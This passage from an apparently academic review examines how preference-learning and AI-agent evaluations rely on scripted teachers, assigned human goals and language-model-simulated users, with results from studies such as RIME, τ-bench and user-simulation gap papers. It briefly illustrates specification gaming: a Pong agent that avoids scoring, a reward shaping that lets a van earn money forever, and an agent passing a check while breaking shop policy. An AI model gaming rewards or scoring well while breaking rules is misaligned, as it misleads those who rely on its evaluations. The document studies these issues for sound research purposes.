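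In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) designed a method for learning from unreliable labels and tested it mainly on the mistake teacher, with error rates of up to 30%. They also asked five students with no background in robotics to help train a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. The students knew the objective and received no other guidance. Their answers disagreed with a reward function written by experts almost 40% of the time, which is more than the mistake teacher's highest error rate.

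Cheng and colleagues call this an error rate. If the students had reversed correct answers at random, 100 labels with that many errors would have contained very little information. Yet the robot learned to do consecutive backflips from 100 of the students' labels. In simulation, the method struggled on some other tasks with thousands of labels and 30% errors. The tasks differ too much for a firm conclusion, but a plausible explanation is that many of the disagreements were over pairs of clips that were almost equally good. The students may also have had a different idea of a good backflip. Cheng and colleagues say that the difference between *B-Pref*'s errors and human ones needs more study.

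The difference affects how a learner should treat surprising answers. RIME compares each label with the prediction of its current reward model and sets aside those that seem too unlikely. If the model gave an answer a probability below one in a thousand, RIME reverses it. This makes sense with the mistake teacher, whose errors don't depend on what is in the clips. With a real user, the surprising answer may be the only sign of an unusual preference, and RIME would record the opposite.

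In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) made the errors depend on what the teacher sees. One of their teachers is more likely to answer wrongly when two clips are similar. Another makes errors related to differences in how hard the robot's joints push, and a third is wrong about exactly the pairs on which the reward model is least certain. They tested RIME with error rates from 10% to 40%. In some settings it did much worse than with random errors, and in most settings algorithms with no special protection against errors did better than RIME. On one walking task, however, RIME handled the errors related to joint forces better than random ones.

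This shows that an algorithm's robustness can depend on the pattern of errors as well as their number, but it is weaker evidence about which pattern people follow. Li and colleagues reasoned about what people find hard to judge, but the program still computed the scripted teacher's correct answer from a known reward and then corrupted it.

### Human and scripted labels side by side

In an early direct comparison of human and scripted labels, Christiano and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks with 700 human labels, and with 350, 700 or 1,400 labels from a perfect scripted teacher. They scored every agent on the task's built-in reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. On most of the seven Atari games they also tested, human labels did about as well as the same number of scripted labels or slightly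 worse.

These results are encouraging for scripted teachers, but two details weaken the comparison. Each human result comes from a single run, while the scripted results are averages of five runs on the robotics tasks and three on Atari. Also, an author supplied the human labels on the Reacher and Cheetah robotics tasks because time was short. An author knows the experiment's purpose and how the algorithm uses the answers, and so is likely to answer more like the scripted teacher than a contractor would.

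Christiano and colleagues had also changed the rewards. The original robotics tasks penalised large forces at the joints. The researchers removed this penalty, which was reasonable because viewers cannot see those forces in a video clip and so could not have taught the agent about them. But the change also brought the reward closer to what human judges could express, before the researchers measured how well human labels matched it.

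On the Ant task, which involves a four-legged walking robot, human labels worked significantly better than scripted ones. The instructions had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot was "standing upright", which helped it learn. The built-in reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but a less useful one. The advantage therefore seems to have come from a hint that the researchers passed to the agent through the contractors' labels. Human labels also had an advantage in the racing game Enduro, where no such hint was reported. People tended to reward any progress towards passing another car, and the agent beat one trained with the same algorithm on the game's own score. In Qbert, agents trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

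An, Zuo and colleagues (2023) found in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* that the source of the labels can change how algorithms compare. They trained three methods on labels from people who had instructions about which behaviours to prefer. On six walking and running datasets, the average normalised scores were 78.8 for their own method, 67.8 for a baseline called PT+IQL and 62.2 for another called PT+CQL. The two baselines learn a reward in the same way but train an agent on it differently. With scripted labels, their own method and PT+IQL performed much as before, but PT+CQL's score fell sharply. They conclude that researchers should not treat the two kinds of label as interchangeable.

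Their own method still had the highest average score with scripted labels, so a scripted test would have correctly identified the best method. But PT+CQL did much worse with scripted labels than with labels from people, so simulation can underestimate a method's performance as well as overestimate it.

A more recent comparison uses demonstrations instead of labels. In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Sagheb and Losey (2025) developed Counter-BC, a method for learning from imperfect demonstrations. It assumes the person may have meant an action close to the one they performed, and looks for a simple policy that fits these nearby actions. Twenty students demonstrated three simulated tasks: crossing an intersection, balancing a pole on a cart and driving round a track. Sagheb and Losey also wrote three synthetic demonstrators, each of which added a different kind of random error to the best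 action.

Sagheb and Losey checked whether the synthetic demonstrators performed about as well as the students. On the intersection task, the students' average reward was 12.3 and the synthetic demonstrators' was 13.1. On the pole task, the averages were 30.3 and 26.6, respectively. They say this does not establish that the errors have the same structure. Two drivers could have the same average reward even though one always turns slightly too late and the other has shaky hands. A learner can average out the second driver's shaking, but averaging the first driver's turns would teach it to turn late.

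The type of synthetic error also affected which method performed best. Counter-BC generally did best with the students and with two of the synthetic demonstrators. The third synthetic demonstrator usually performs the best action and occasionally a random variation on it. An older method called BCND sometimes did better with this one. BCND copies the most common action, which for this demonstrator is always the right one. A researcher who tested only on that demonstrator could have chosen BCND, although Counter-BC learned better from the students.

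Sagheb and Losey then had the same 20 people teach a real robot arm to play air hockey. Robots trained with Counter-BC hit the puck more often than those trained with the other methods. This is good evidence that the method works despite human clumsiness when everyone has the same goal. Sagheb and Losey warn that if the demonstrators had different goals, Counter-BC would probably learn only one of them.

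### How recent papers test their methods

Most of the algorithms compared from 2017 to 2024 have been superseded, but the way of testing has changed less. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that starts from as few as 10 labelled pairs of clips and uses a video model to label thousands more. For the main benchmarks, a scripted teacher produces the first labels from the true reward, which the paper describes as common practice. With so few initial labels, a misunderstanding in one or two human answers could spread to many of the automatic labels.

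Some recent papers simulate several people who want different things. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) scores each stretch of robot behaviour on three features and gives each scripted user a different set of weights for them. It then adds labelling errors using *B-Pref*'s scheme to make the users more realistic. This checks whether a method can keep different preferences apart, which a test with a single scripted teacher cannot do. Each simulated user still has only one set of weights, so the setup does not represent a person whose own preferences conflict.

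*LEMUR* (2026) also learns from teachers with conflicting preferences, and adds a human experiment to its scripted tests. One teacher had written instructions to prefer fast running in a simulated cheetah, and the other had instructions to prefer calm movement that takes little effort. Training on the first teacher's answers alone produced long, bounding strides, while training on the second's alone produced a low crouch. Combining both teachers' answers with LEMUR's method produced a compromise. Both teachers were among the paper's authors, an arrangement the paper describes as usual in earlier work. According to the paper, the experiment shows that the method can work with human feedback, but does not measure how non-experts would behave.

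The simulated teacher of 2017 made no errors, and later tests have added errors that depend on the clip and users who disagree. But in all of these scripted tests, a fixed reward function written by the researchers still determines the correct answer. Some researchers now use language models to play the user, which changes how the simulated person answers but raises questions about what that person wants.

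### What simulated people are useful for

Simulation is very good at finding bugs. Christiano and colleagues tried training a reward model only on labels collected at the start, instead of collecting more as the agent improved. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, so rallies went on endlessly. The researchers could see immediately that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward, because they knew what the true reward was. With a real user, they might have wondered whether the person enjoyed long rallies.

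Simulating the user also lets researchers isolate a cause. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), Reddy, Dragan and colleagues tested whether a learner should ask about imagined situations as well as ones it has encountered. In one task, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a trap. It started near the goal and far from the trap during training, but near the trap in the test. Learners that asked only about situations they had reached never found out about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. The learner that asked about imagined situations identified every unsafe position, and its agent never entered one. The simulated user answered perfectly in every condition, so differences in answer quality could not explain the result.

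That study deliberately gave the learner ideal conditions. It showed that the questions were worth asking, but not that real users could answer them. Users may find imagined situations hard to judge, a problem Reddy and colleagues note for strange, computer-generated views of a racetrack.

Simulation also lets a researcher compare a learner with an ideal one that is told in advance how each user teaches, which no study of real users could provide. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated people teaching a robot which screws count as short. Some pointed to a screw near the boundary between short and long, while others pointed to any short screw at random. The robot that learned each user's way of teaching made fewer sorting errors than robots that assumed everyone taught alike. Even when 90% of users pointed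 to a screw near the boundary and the robot initially assumed an even split, its performance approached that of the ideal robot.

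## Tests on human participants who are given a goal

A user study replaces the scripted teacher with people. But if researchers give the participants a goal and score the system against it, the researchers are still supplying the true intent.

### An instruction turned into numbers

In the coffee robot study, participants answered six questions per task. The instruction, as Tung and colleagues report it, mentions only electronics, but the answer key assigns weights of [−0.1, −0.1, −2.0, −1.0] to fruit, accessories, electronics and path length. A unit of path length is penalized half as much as a point above the laptop, so participants had to guess how long a detour was worth taking.

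A simple calculation shows how much a different guess could matter. If the four features vary independently and by the same amount, the correlation between a participant's weights w and the key's weights v is:

ρ = Σ wᵢvᵢ / √(Σ wᵢ² · Σ vᵢ²)

A participant who gives the objects the same weights as the key but ignores path length has the weights [−0.1, −0.1, −2.0, 0]. The correlation between these weights and the key is 4.02 / √(4.02 × 5.02), or about 0.89. The table gives the same calculation for other imaginary participants. These numbers are illustrations, not results from the study.

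| What the participant cares about | Weights | Correlation with the key |
|---|---|---|
| The same things as the key | [−0.1, −0.1, −2.0, −1.0] | 1.00 |
| Objects as in the key, and path length twice as much | [−0.1, −0.1, −2.0, −2.0] | 0.95 |
| Objects as in the key, but not path length | [−0.1, −0.1, −2.0, 0] | 0.89 |
| Path length only | [0, 0, 0, −1.0] | 0.45 |

A robot that inferred each participant's intent perfectly would get the score in the last column. The participant in the third row followed the instruction exactly but would still lower the robot's score. The participant in the last row could be one of the outliers that Tung and colleagues attributed to people possibly not following instructions.

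The median correlation of 0.97 on this task may not rule out the third row, because Tung and colleagues calculated the correlation over a grid of feature values whose ranges came from sampled paths, and those ranges may not have been equal. If path length varied half as much as the other features, the correlation with the key would be about 0.97 even for a participant who ignored path length. The median is good evidence that the robot learned to avoid electronics, but weak evidence about the trade-off between electronics and delay.

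The same people also chose routes for a delivery robot. They were told to avoid crossing asphalt roads, and that the robot could cross grass but might use more energy doing so. In the key, this hint about grass became a weight of −2.0. The other weights were −5.0 for asphalt, −1.0 for path length, and −0.1 each for paved and concrete surfaces. The median correlation was 0.78. The small number of questions probably explains more of the shortfall than differences in how participants weighted the hint, since the method needed about 16 questions on this task with scripted users. Differences in weighting could explain part of it, but under the same simplifying assumptions, someone who ignored the hint would still have a correlation of 0.93 with the key, and someone who thought grass as bad as asphalt would have one of 0.92.

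The study is more convincing as a comparison of methods, because every participant used three of them and presumably kept the same private view of path length throughout. On the coffee task, the median was 0.75 for a method that showed random paths in randomly varied scenes, and 0.51 for one that showed paths based on its current best guess. On the delivery task, the medians were 0.57 and 0.38. CRED's advantage was statistically significant in every case except the comparison with random paths on the coffee task. Participants' ratings of how easy it was to choose between paths, which don't depend on the key, were also higher for CRED, with a median of 6.0 out of 7 against 4.5 for random paths and 5.0 for the best-guess method.

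Tung and colleagues tested a narrower range of goals with people than with scripted users. Each of the ten scripted users had different weights, chosen to be far apart, whereas all 25 participants had the same assigned goal on each task. Assigning goals to participants predates CRED. In 2019, Palan and colleagues told participants the robot arm's goal when they tested DemPref, a method that learns from both demonstrations and comparisons.

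### A house from a blueprint

An assigned goal can be much more exact than "avoid electronics". In the Minecraft study by Laidlaw and colleagues, participants saw a transparent blueprint over the building site that showed the correct block for every position. The assistant could not see this plan. Each correct placement or removal of a block earned a reward of 1, and each incorrect one earned −1.

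Sixteen people took part. Each had a different house and built it five times: once for practice, once alone, once with the AssistanceZero assistant, once with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and once with an expert human helper. The order of the last four varied between participants, because people get faster at building a house they have built before. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, the average ratings were 3.1 for AssistanceZero, 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. Participants also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

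Laidlaw and colleagues took the houses from an earlier project that had asked people to build any house they liked, so the goals were houses that other people had once wanted to build. A blueprint leaves little doubt about what the instruction means, so the key matches the instruction far better than in the coffee study. But it also leaves the participant nothing to decide. Someone designing their own house might choose the windows only after seeing the walls, and an assistant that finished the walls first could influence that choice. In this experiment, a departure from the blueprint would count as an error even if it improved the house.

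Laidlaw and colleagues also used the blueprint to test their human models before using one to train the assistant. They recorded five people in 18 building sessions, had each model build houses from the same kind of blueprint, and measured how well it predicted the players' actions. Lower cross-entropy in the table means the model gave a higher probability to what players did when they built alone.

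| Human model | Cross-entropy | House finished after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking, approximately Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| Reward-seeking, with look-ahead planning | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation of recorded players | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real players | – | 42% | 95% |

The approximately Boltzmann-rational model predicted real players worst and built much faster than they did. Imitation predicted individual actions best but built too slowly, probably because small errors added up. Laidlaw and colleagues chose a combination of imitation and planning, which came close to real players on both measures. These comparisons cover only five people, who had a complete plan and, in the sessions without a helper, instructions to build quickly and efficiently. They don't show that the same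 model would predict someone who was making up the design along the way.

### When payment controls what people want

Experimental economists also need participants to adopt assigned values, because they can't test a theory about prices without knowing what the goods are worth to each trader. So they pay people according to what they trade, an approach called induced value that Vernon Smith set out in 1976.

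Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, starts from an assumption he calls nonsatiation: if two options differ only in how much money they bring, and choosing costs nothing, people choose more money. Suppose an experimenter will buy back a participant's first token for $5, the second for $3 and the third for $1. If tokens cost $2 each, the participant earns most by buying two. This is true for someone who badly needs the money and for someone who hardly cares about it. More generally, a buyer who receives R(q) for q tokens at price p will maximise:

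U(R(q) − p · q)

U is the value the person puts on money. As long as U always rises with money, the best quantity is where R′(q) = p, meaning that the next token brings in exactly what it costs. This condition doesn't depend on U, so the experimenter knows how many tokens the person should want without knowing how the person values money.

For this control to work, payment has to depend on the participant's choices, which economists call salience. Smith observes that a participant with no claim on the experimenter's money has no more reason to buy tokens than an investor has to buy shares with no right to the company's earnings. The payment also has to outweigh everything else the participant cares about, which economists call dominance. Trading takes attention and effort, so Smith recommends rewards that are large compared with the difficulty of the task, and experimenters often add a small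 commission for every trade. Participants may also care how much others earn, so experimenters usually keep each person's payoffs private.

Neither the coffee study nor the Minecraft study meets the condition of salience. Laidlaw and colleagues gave each participant a $20 gift card for taking part, and Tung and colleagues report no payment that depended on the answers. Nobody could earn more by choosing well, so envy over payoffs was unlikely to be a problem, but money also gave participants no reason to want what the researchers had assigned. Dominance fails for the same reason, since a participant who clicked at random to finish early would have lost nothing.

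The assigned goals could still have motivated participants. Smith recognises that people may enjoy doing well in an experiment for its own sake, and that this does no harm if they enjoy larger make-believe profits more than smaller ones. Building a house to match a blueprint is a recognisable game, so many players probably wanted to finish it. The coffee task gave participants less reason to care about succeeding. Smith also thinks that telling participants to act as if profits were real can be informative, but he expects the results to vary more with the experimenter, the group of participants and the complexity of the task. His caution applies equally to tests of chat assistants in which people role-play customers.

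Tung and colleagues could have met Smith's conditions by giving each participant $10 and deducting the key's penalties for the path the robot finally took. Participants would then have seen how much a longer path cost them and had a reason to care. This would be more convincing evidence that the robot can infer a goal its user is actually pursuing. However, that goal would be to keep the $10, and a participant might pursue it without caring about anyone's laptop. Payment makes the key more accurate by replacing the participant's own preferences with the experimenter's.

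Smith argues that critics who call an experiment unrealistic should ask whether the missing feature is part of the theory being tested. If it is not, the criticism applies to the theory as much as to the experiment. The usual theory of intent inference has a fixed reward and no term for being undecided, so an experiment that assigns participants a settled goal tests the theory under its own assumptions. Smith also expects laboratory findings to apply only where conditions are similar, and asks researchers to check this in the field. For intent inference, conditions would be similar when users already know what they want and could write it down.

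### Using a known reward to test the human model

Assigned goals are particularly useful for studying how people turn wants into choices, because researchers don't need a human model to work out what the participants want. If participants adopt the reward they are taught, researchers can put it into two competing human models and see which predicts their answers better.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, used this method to study how people compare pairs of short clips. Most preference learning assumes that people go by partial return, the total reward Σr within each clip:

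P(clip 1 preferred) = logistic(Σr₁ − Σr₂)

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), turns a difference into a probability. The result is the Boltzmann formula for two options with β = 1. Knox and colleagues proposed that people go by regret instead, which is how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When every action has a certain outcome, the formulas are:

regret = V*(start) − [Σr + V*(end)]

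P(clip 1 preferred) = logistic(regret₂ − regret₁)

V* is the total reward that a perfect player would collect from a given position onwards.

Suppose a van earns $50 for reaching its destination and pays $1 for every other move. It is five moves away, so a perfect driver would make 50 − 4 = $46. In the first clip, the van makes two moves towards the destination, after which a perfect driver would make $48. In the second, it makes two moves away from it, after which a perfect driver would make $44. Both clips have a partial return of −$2, so the partial-return model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. The regret of the first clip is 46 − (−2 + 48) = 0, and that of the second is 46 − (−2 + 44) = 4. The regret model therefore predicts that people prefer the first clip 98% of the time.

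When outcomes depend on luck, regret measures the quality of the decision. It adds up the difference between the best action's expected value, V*(s), and the expected value of the action taken, Q*(s, a):

regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

A clip of someone buying a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, but it has positive regret if the ticket was a bad bet.

Knox and colleagues proved that a learner with unlimited answers based on regret could find a reward with the same best policies as the true one. Answers based on partial return don't guarantee this. For example, adding $2 to the reward for every move turns the van's cost of $1 per move into a gain of $1. Comparisons between clips of equal length stay the same because both totals rise by the same amount, but the van can now earn money forever by never arriving.

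This is a reason to hope that people judge by regret, but it doesn't show that they do. To find out, Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a delivery game on a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50, and either ended the game. Each move cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick, while a coin added $1 and a roadblock subtracted $1. The instructions avoided the word "reward" and described the aim as making the most money for the delivery vehicle. Participants practised on maps that each introduced one or two rules, drove twice on the map used in the experiment, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips.

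Participants then took a test on the rules. Knox and colleagues removed 58 people who scored too low, and another 35 who had at least once preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. That left 50 people and 1,812 answers. Removing so many people makes it more believable that the rest understood the reward, but the findings describe about a third of those who took part, and a deployed system can't dismiss users who misunderstand a task.

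The regret model predicted the remaining answers better than the partial return model did. Its average log loss was 0.573, compared with 0.620 for partial return and 0.693 for giving every answer a 50% chance. The typical probability assigned to a participant's answer was therefore about 56% under regret and 54% under partial return. Both models left a lot unexplained, although some clips were nearly equal and participants could answer "same".

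Knox and colleagues also fitted a more flexible model with separate weights for the start of a clip, the reward within it and the end. Regret corresponds to weights of −1, 1 and 1, and partial return to 0, 1 and 0. The fitted weights, scaled so that the largest was 1, were −0.53, 1.0 and 0.94, with a log loss of 0.548. Participants apparently cared almost as much about where the van ended up as about the money it made in the clip. They made less allowance for a bad starting position than the regret weights imply.

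The choice of model also affected how well a learner could drive after training on the answers. With small sets of answers, a learner that assumed regret found a nearly optimal way to drive more often than one that assumed partial return. With large sets, both always did, but the partial-return learner needed extra comparisons to do so. Using only the first batch of answers, it did worse than random driving, so Knox and colleagues collected more comparisons chosen to improve its performance.

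The conclusion that people judge by regret depends on their having adopted the taught reward and nothing else. Rearranging the formula for certain outcomes gives:

−regret = Σ [r + V*(s′) − V*(s)]

The right-hand side is the partial return under a shaped reward, with V* as the potential. Someone who judges by regret and cares only about the dollar rewards they were taught will therefore answer exactly like someone who judges by partial return and also enjoys getting closer to the destination. Participants could easily have come to enjoy this by playing a delivery game. The comprehension test gave partial credit to people who chose both "maximize profit" and "get to a specific location" as the goal.

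Payment tied to the game could have made the taught reward more credible, but participants received a flat $5, and the dollars in the game were imaginary. The distinction may not matter for a robot that only has to find the best route, because shaping leaves that route unchanged, but it matters more for a claim about how people think. Even so, partial return combined with the taught dollars alone clearly describes these participants poorly, and researchers could not have established that without assigning a reward.

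### Training people to fit the model

When a human model fits people badly, researchers can also try to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of doing this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, includes this kind of preference learning. They wanted to change how people used their underlying rewards to compare clips, without changing the rewards themselves.

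| What the researchers did | Target model | People in the influenced and control groups | Fit to the target model, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each clip's partial return or regret | Partial return | 39 and 42 | Better |
| | Regret | 43 and 42 | Better |
| Taught people to calculate and use it | Partial return | 10 and 10 | Better |
| | Regret | 10 and 10 | Better |
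| Taught it in one game, then tested people in another | Partial return | 10 and 10 | Better |
| | Regret | 10 and 10 | No clear difference |
| Changed only the question | Partial return | 9 and 9 | Slightly better |
| | Regret | 9 and 9 | Slightly better, but not statistically significant |

Researchers can display the numbers only if they already know the reward, so this would not help them find out what someone wants. Teaching participants is more practical. In the partial-return group, participants learned to calculate a clip's "score so far", practised using it to choose between clips, and received feedback on whether their choices were correct. The instructions also warned them against choosing a path because the van looked likely to score more later. In the main experiment, the researchers asked the control group "Which path do you prefer?" and asked the trained group which path had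 the highest score so far.

That question has a correct answer whatever the participant prefers. The improved fit shows that people can learn and apply a calculation, but it gives little evidence about whether they would compare clips this way if asked what they wanted. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also asked participants how often they agreed with the rule they had learned. On a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"), the average was 4.2 for partial return and 6.3 for regret. Training in partial return thus made answers more consistent with the model even though participants had doubts about the rule. The answers may have become more reliable but less valid as statements of preference.

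Answers that fit the model better didn't always help a learner recover the reward. After training in regret, participants' answers led to nearly optimal driving more often than the control group's did. After training in partial return, their answers led to worse driving, even though they matched the model better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity in partial return, which can prevent a learner from determining whether each extra move is good or bad.

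The groups may also have differed in more than their training. In the main teaching experiment, the researchers removed and replaced 9 of 19 people in the control group and 9 of 19 in the partial-return group for failing checks of understanding or attention, but only 1 of 11 in the regret group. Learning about regret may have helped people understand the game, which could also have improved their answers.

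Changing the question is a lighter intervention, since participants still have to make a judgement. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved answers slightly towards partial return. Asking which reflected "better decision-making" had no significant effect in the standard game. In a version with tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to draw attention to where the van ended up as well as the money it made. They had designed this question with another model in mind, but its only significant effect was to shift answers towards regret, which in this version rewards good decisions regardless of luck.

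Training users can still be a sensible engineering choice. Telegraph operators, for example, learn Morse code so that the person at the other end can read their messages. If everyone who uses a robot takes the same short course, a high recovery score among people who have taken it is relevant evidence, but it doesn't support the claim that the human model describes people who haven't.

The evidence on trained users so far also comes from assigned goals. The second game, about a spaceship returning to Earth, had different rewards from the first, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught participants those rewards before asking for comparisons. Testing whether people can apply the training to their own preferences would require a separate study. Someone choosing a path for their own coffee would first have to decide how much the laptop matters, and learning to add up a score doesn't help with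 that decision.

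## Tests with language models playing the user

Many researchers now give the assigned goal to a simulated user, a language model instructed to play a person with a given task or profile, so that they don't have to recruit people for every test of an assistant. Unlike a scripted teacher, which can only rate or compare options, a simulated user can hold a conversation in which it gives vague answers, says it has forgotten an order number or asks a question.

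### A customer with written instructions

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this kind. An AI agent working for a shop or an airline has the company's policy document and tools for reading and changing a database of orders or bookings. A language model plays the customer and receives a written goal that the agent can't see, so the agent has to find out what the customer wants by talking. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one final state that the researchers recorded as correct.

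One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these things, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order. The agent should therefore return the bottle, refund her credit card, and tell her the two amounts, $54.04 and $41.64. The score is:

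r = r_action × r_output

Here r_action is 1 if the final database matches the key exactly and 0 otherwise, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information. An agent would score 0 if it exchanged the bed and the chair, or if it returned the bottle without mentioning the $41.64. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can score 1 and still break a rule, for instance by processing the return before the customer confirms it.

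This check works only if each goal has one correct outcome. If the instructions leave out how the customer wants to pay, the model playing the customer may choose a gift card in one run and a credit card in the next. Yao and colleagues therefore drafted each instruction, ran a conversation, removed any ambiguity it exposed, and repeated this until they were certain none remained. This makes scoring fast and objective, but it also means every customer in the benchmark knows from the start what they want in every situation that affects the score.

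Yao and colleagues also measure reliability, using the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If c of n recorded attempts succeeded, the estimate for that task is:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. With six successes in eight attempts, the estimate for two attempts is 15/28, or 54%. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its score for eight attempts was about 25%. The wording of the conversation varies between attempts while the goal stays the same, so the score measures how reliably an agent works out what the user wants and does it.

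### Replacing the simulated customers with people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether simulated customers behave like human ones. The researchers had 451 crowd workers in the United States play the customers in the benchmark's 165 tasks, with three different people attempting each task. Thirty-one language models played the same customers, and both the workers and the models dealt with the same agent, GPT-5.2.

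The researchers combined their comparisons into an index from 0 to 100, the average of six scores. Four of these compare how the customers behave: their style of communication, how much information they volunteer and when, how they ask for clarification, and how they react to the agent. Each is an average over several simple measures, such as the percentage of messages with polite words. If M is the model's figure and H is the human one, the score for a measure is:

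Dice = 100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of 48. Messages of three words or fewer made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of 7. The fifth component compares the model's ratings of the agent with people's ratings. The sixth compares how often the agent succeeded with each kind of customer on tasks of similar difficulty.

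The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. When Zhou and colleagues compared groups of participants with one another in the same way, the score was 92.7. Most of the shortfall came from DeepSeek's communication style and its ratings of the agent. Its score for the agent's success rate was 88.1, close to the participants' 91.9.

Some differences in style also make the agent's job easier. In one task, a participant returning an air purifier gave the name and postcode as "Daiki Johnson 80273", was unsure which order it came from, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the customer, gave the details in full sentences and finished in three turns. In another task, the agent opened the wrong booking. The participant answered "Wrong reservation" more than once, but the simulated customer apologised and let the agent move on to something else. Zhou and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate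 what they call an "easy mode" for agents.

Asking the simulator to act more like a person did not fix the problem. On 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and push back. It became less polite, as intended, but the share of its messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people. Its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

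Participants also judged whether the agent had completed their assigned task, and their judgements often disagreed with the database check. They considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check. Some may have overlooked a mistake in the order, and later audits of the benchmark found faults in its tasks and scoring. Participants considered the agent unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of the conversations that passed. This group includes cases in which the agent rightly refused a request that the shop's policy did not allow.

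### One simulated customer for many kinds of people

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first tested how much the choice of simulator affects the agent's success rate. They kept GPT-4o as the agent on the benchmark's 115 retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each figure averages three runs that typically differed by about three points, so chance could account for some of the gap.

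They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customers in 18 of these tasks, with each person doing four. Most groups had about 40 people, but the oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers had only 22. The calibration error in the table is the average gap, across six levels of task difficulty, between the agent's success rate with people and its success rate with simulated customers.

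| Participants | Age | Calibration error, in percentage points | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 18–34 | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| US, Standard American English | 35–54 | 11.3 | 52.2% |
| US, Standard American English | 55+ | 14.5 | 52.1% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18–34 | 18.9 | 41.0% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 35–54 | 21.6 | 39.9% |
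| US, African American Vernacular English | 55+ | 20.5 | 33.4% |
| India | 18–34 | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| Kenya | 18–34 | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 18–34 | 17.6 | 43.7% |

The clearest difference is between the two American dialects. Across all ages, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of Standard American English speakers' tasks and 39.4% of African American Vernacular English speakers' tasks, with calibration errors of 11.7 and 20.3 points, respectively. The gap in success remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. They recruited White speakers of the first dialect and Black speakers of the second, so they can't separate the effect of dialect from that of other differences between the groups.

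About half of the larger calibration error reflects the agent's lower success rate, because the simulated average on these tasks was 50.0%. The variation with age within each dialect is harder to interpret, because forty people doing four tasks each provide only about 27 conversations per difficulty level. With so few conversations, chance alone can produce an error of several points.

Seshadri and colleagues also told the simulated customers to be less polite, which made them more like some groups of participants but less like another. Calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and by 6.2 for Indian participants, but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English.

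### Whether simulators inflate success

In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose models than with people. The rate was lower with four models trained specially to imitate users, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to difficulty in following the task instructions, not to greater realism.

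Seshadri and colleagues found a smaller difference, with the agent succeeding 45.2% of the time with American participants and 50.0% with simulated customers. The direction of the difference varied with task difficulty. On the hardest tasks, the agent succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants but never with simulated customers. On moderately difficult tasks, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people and 60% in simulation. These two errors average 25.9 points in size, but they mostly cancel, leaving a net difference of about 5 points.

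Part of the contrast comes from how Seshadri and colleagues chose their tasks. They ran each retail task five times with simulated customers, then picked three tasks with no successes, three with one success, and so on up to five. This set the simulated average at 50% before any person took part. Five runs are also too few to measure difficulty precisely. An agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time will fail all five runs with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Repeating the simulation would therefore probably have raised the success rate on the tasks that looked hardest, even without human customers.

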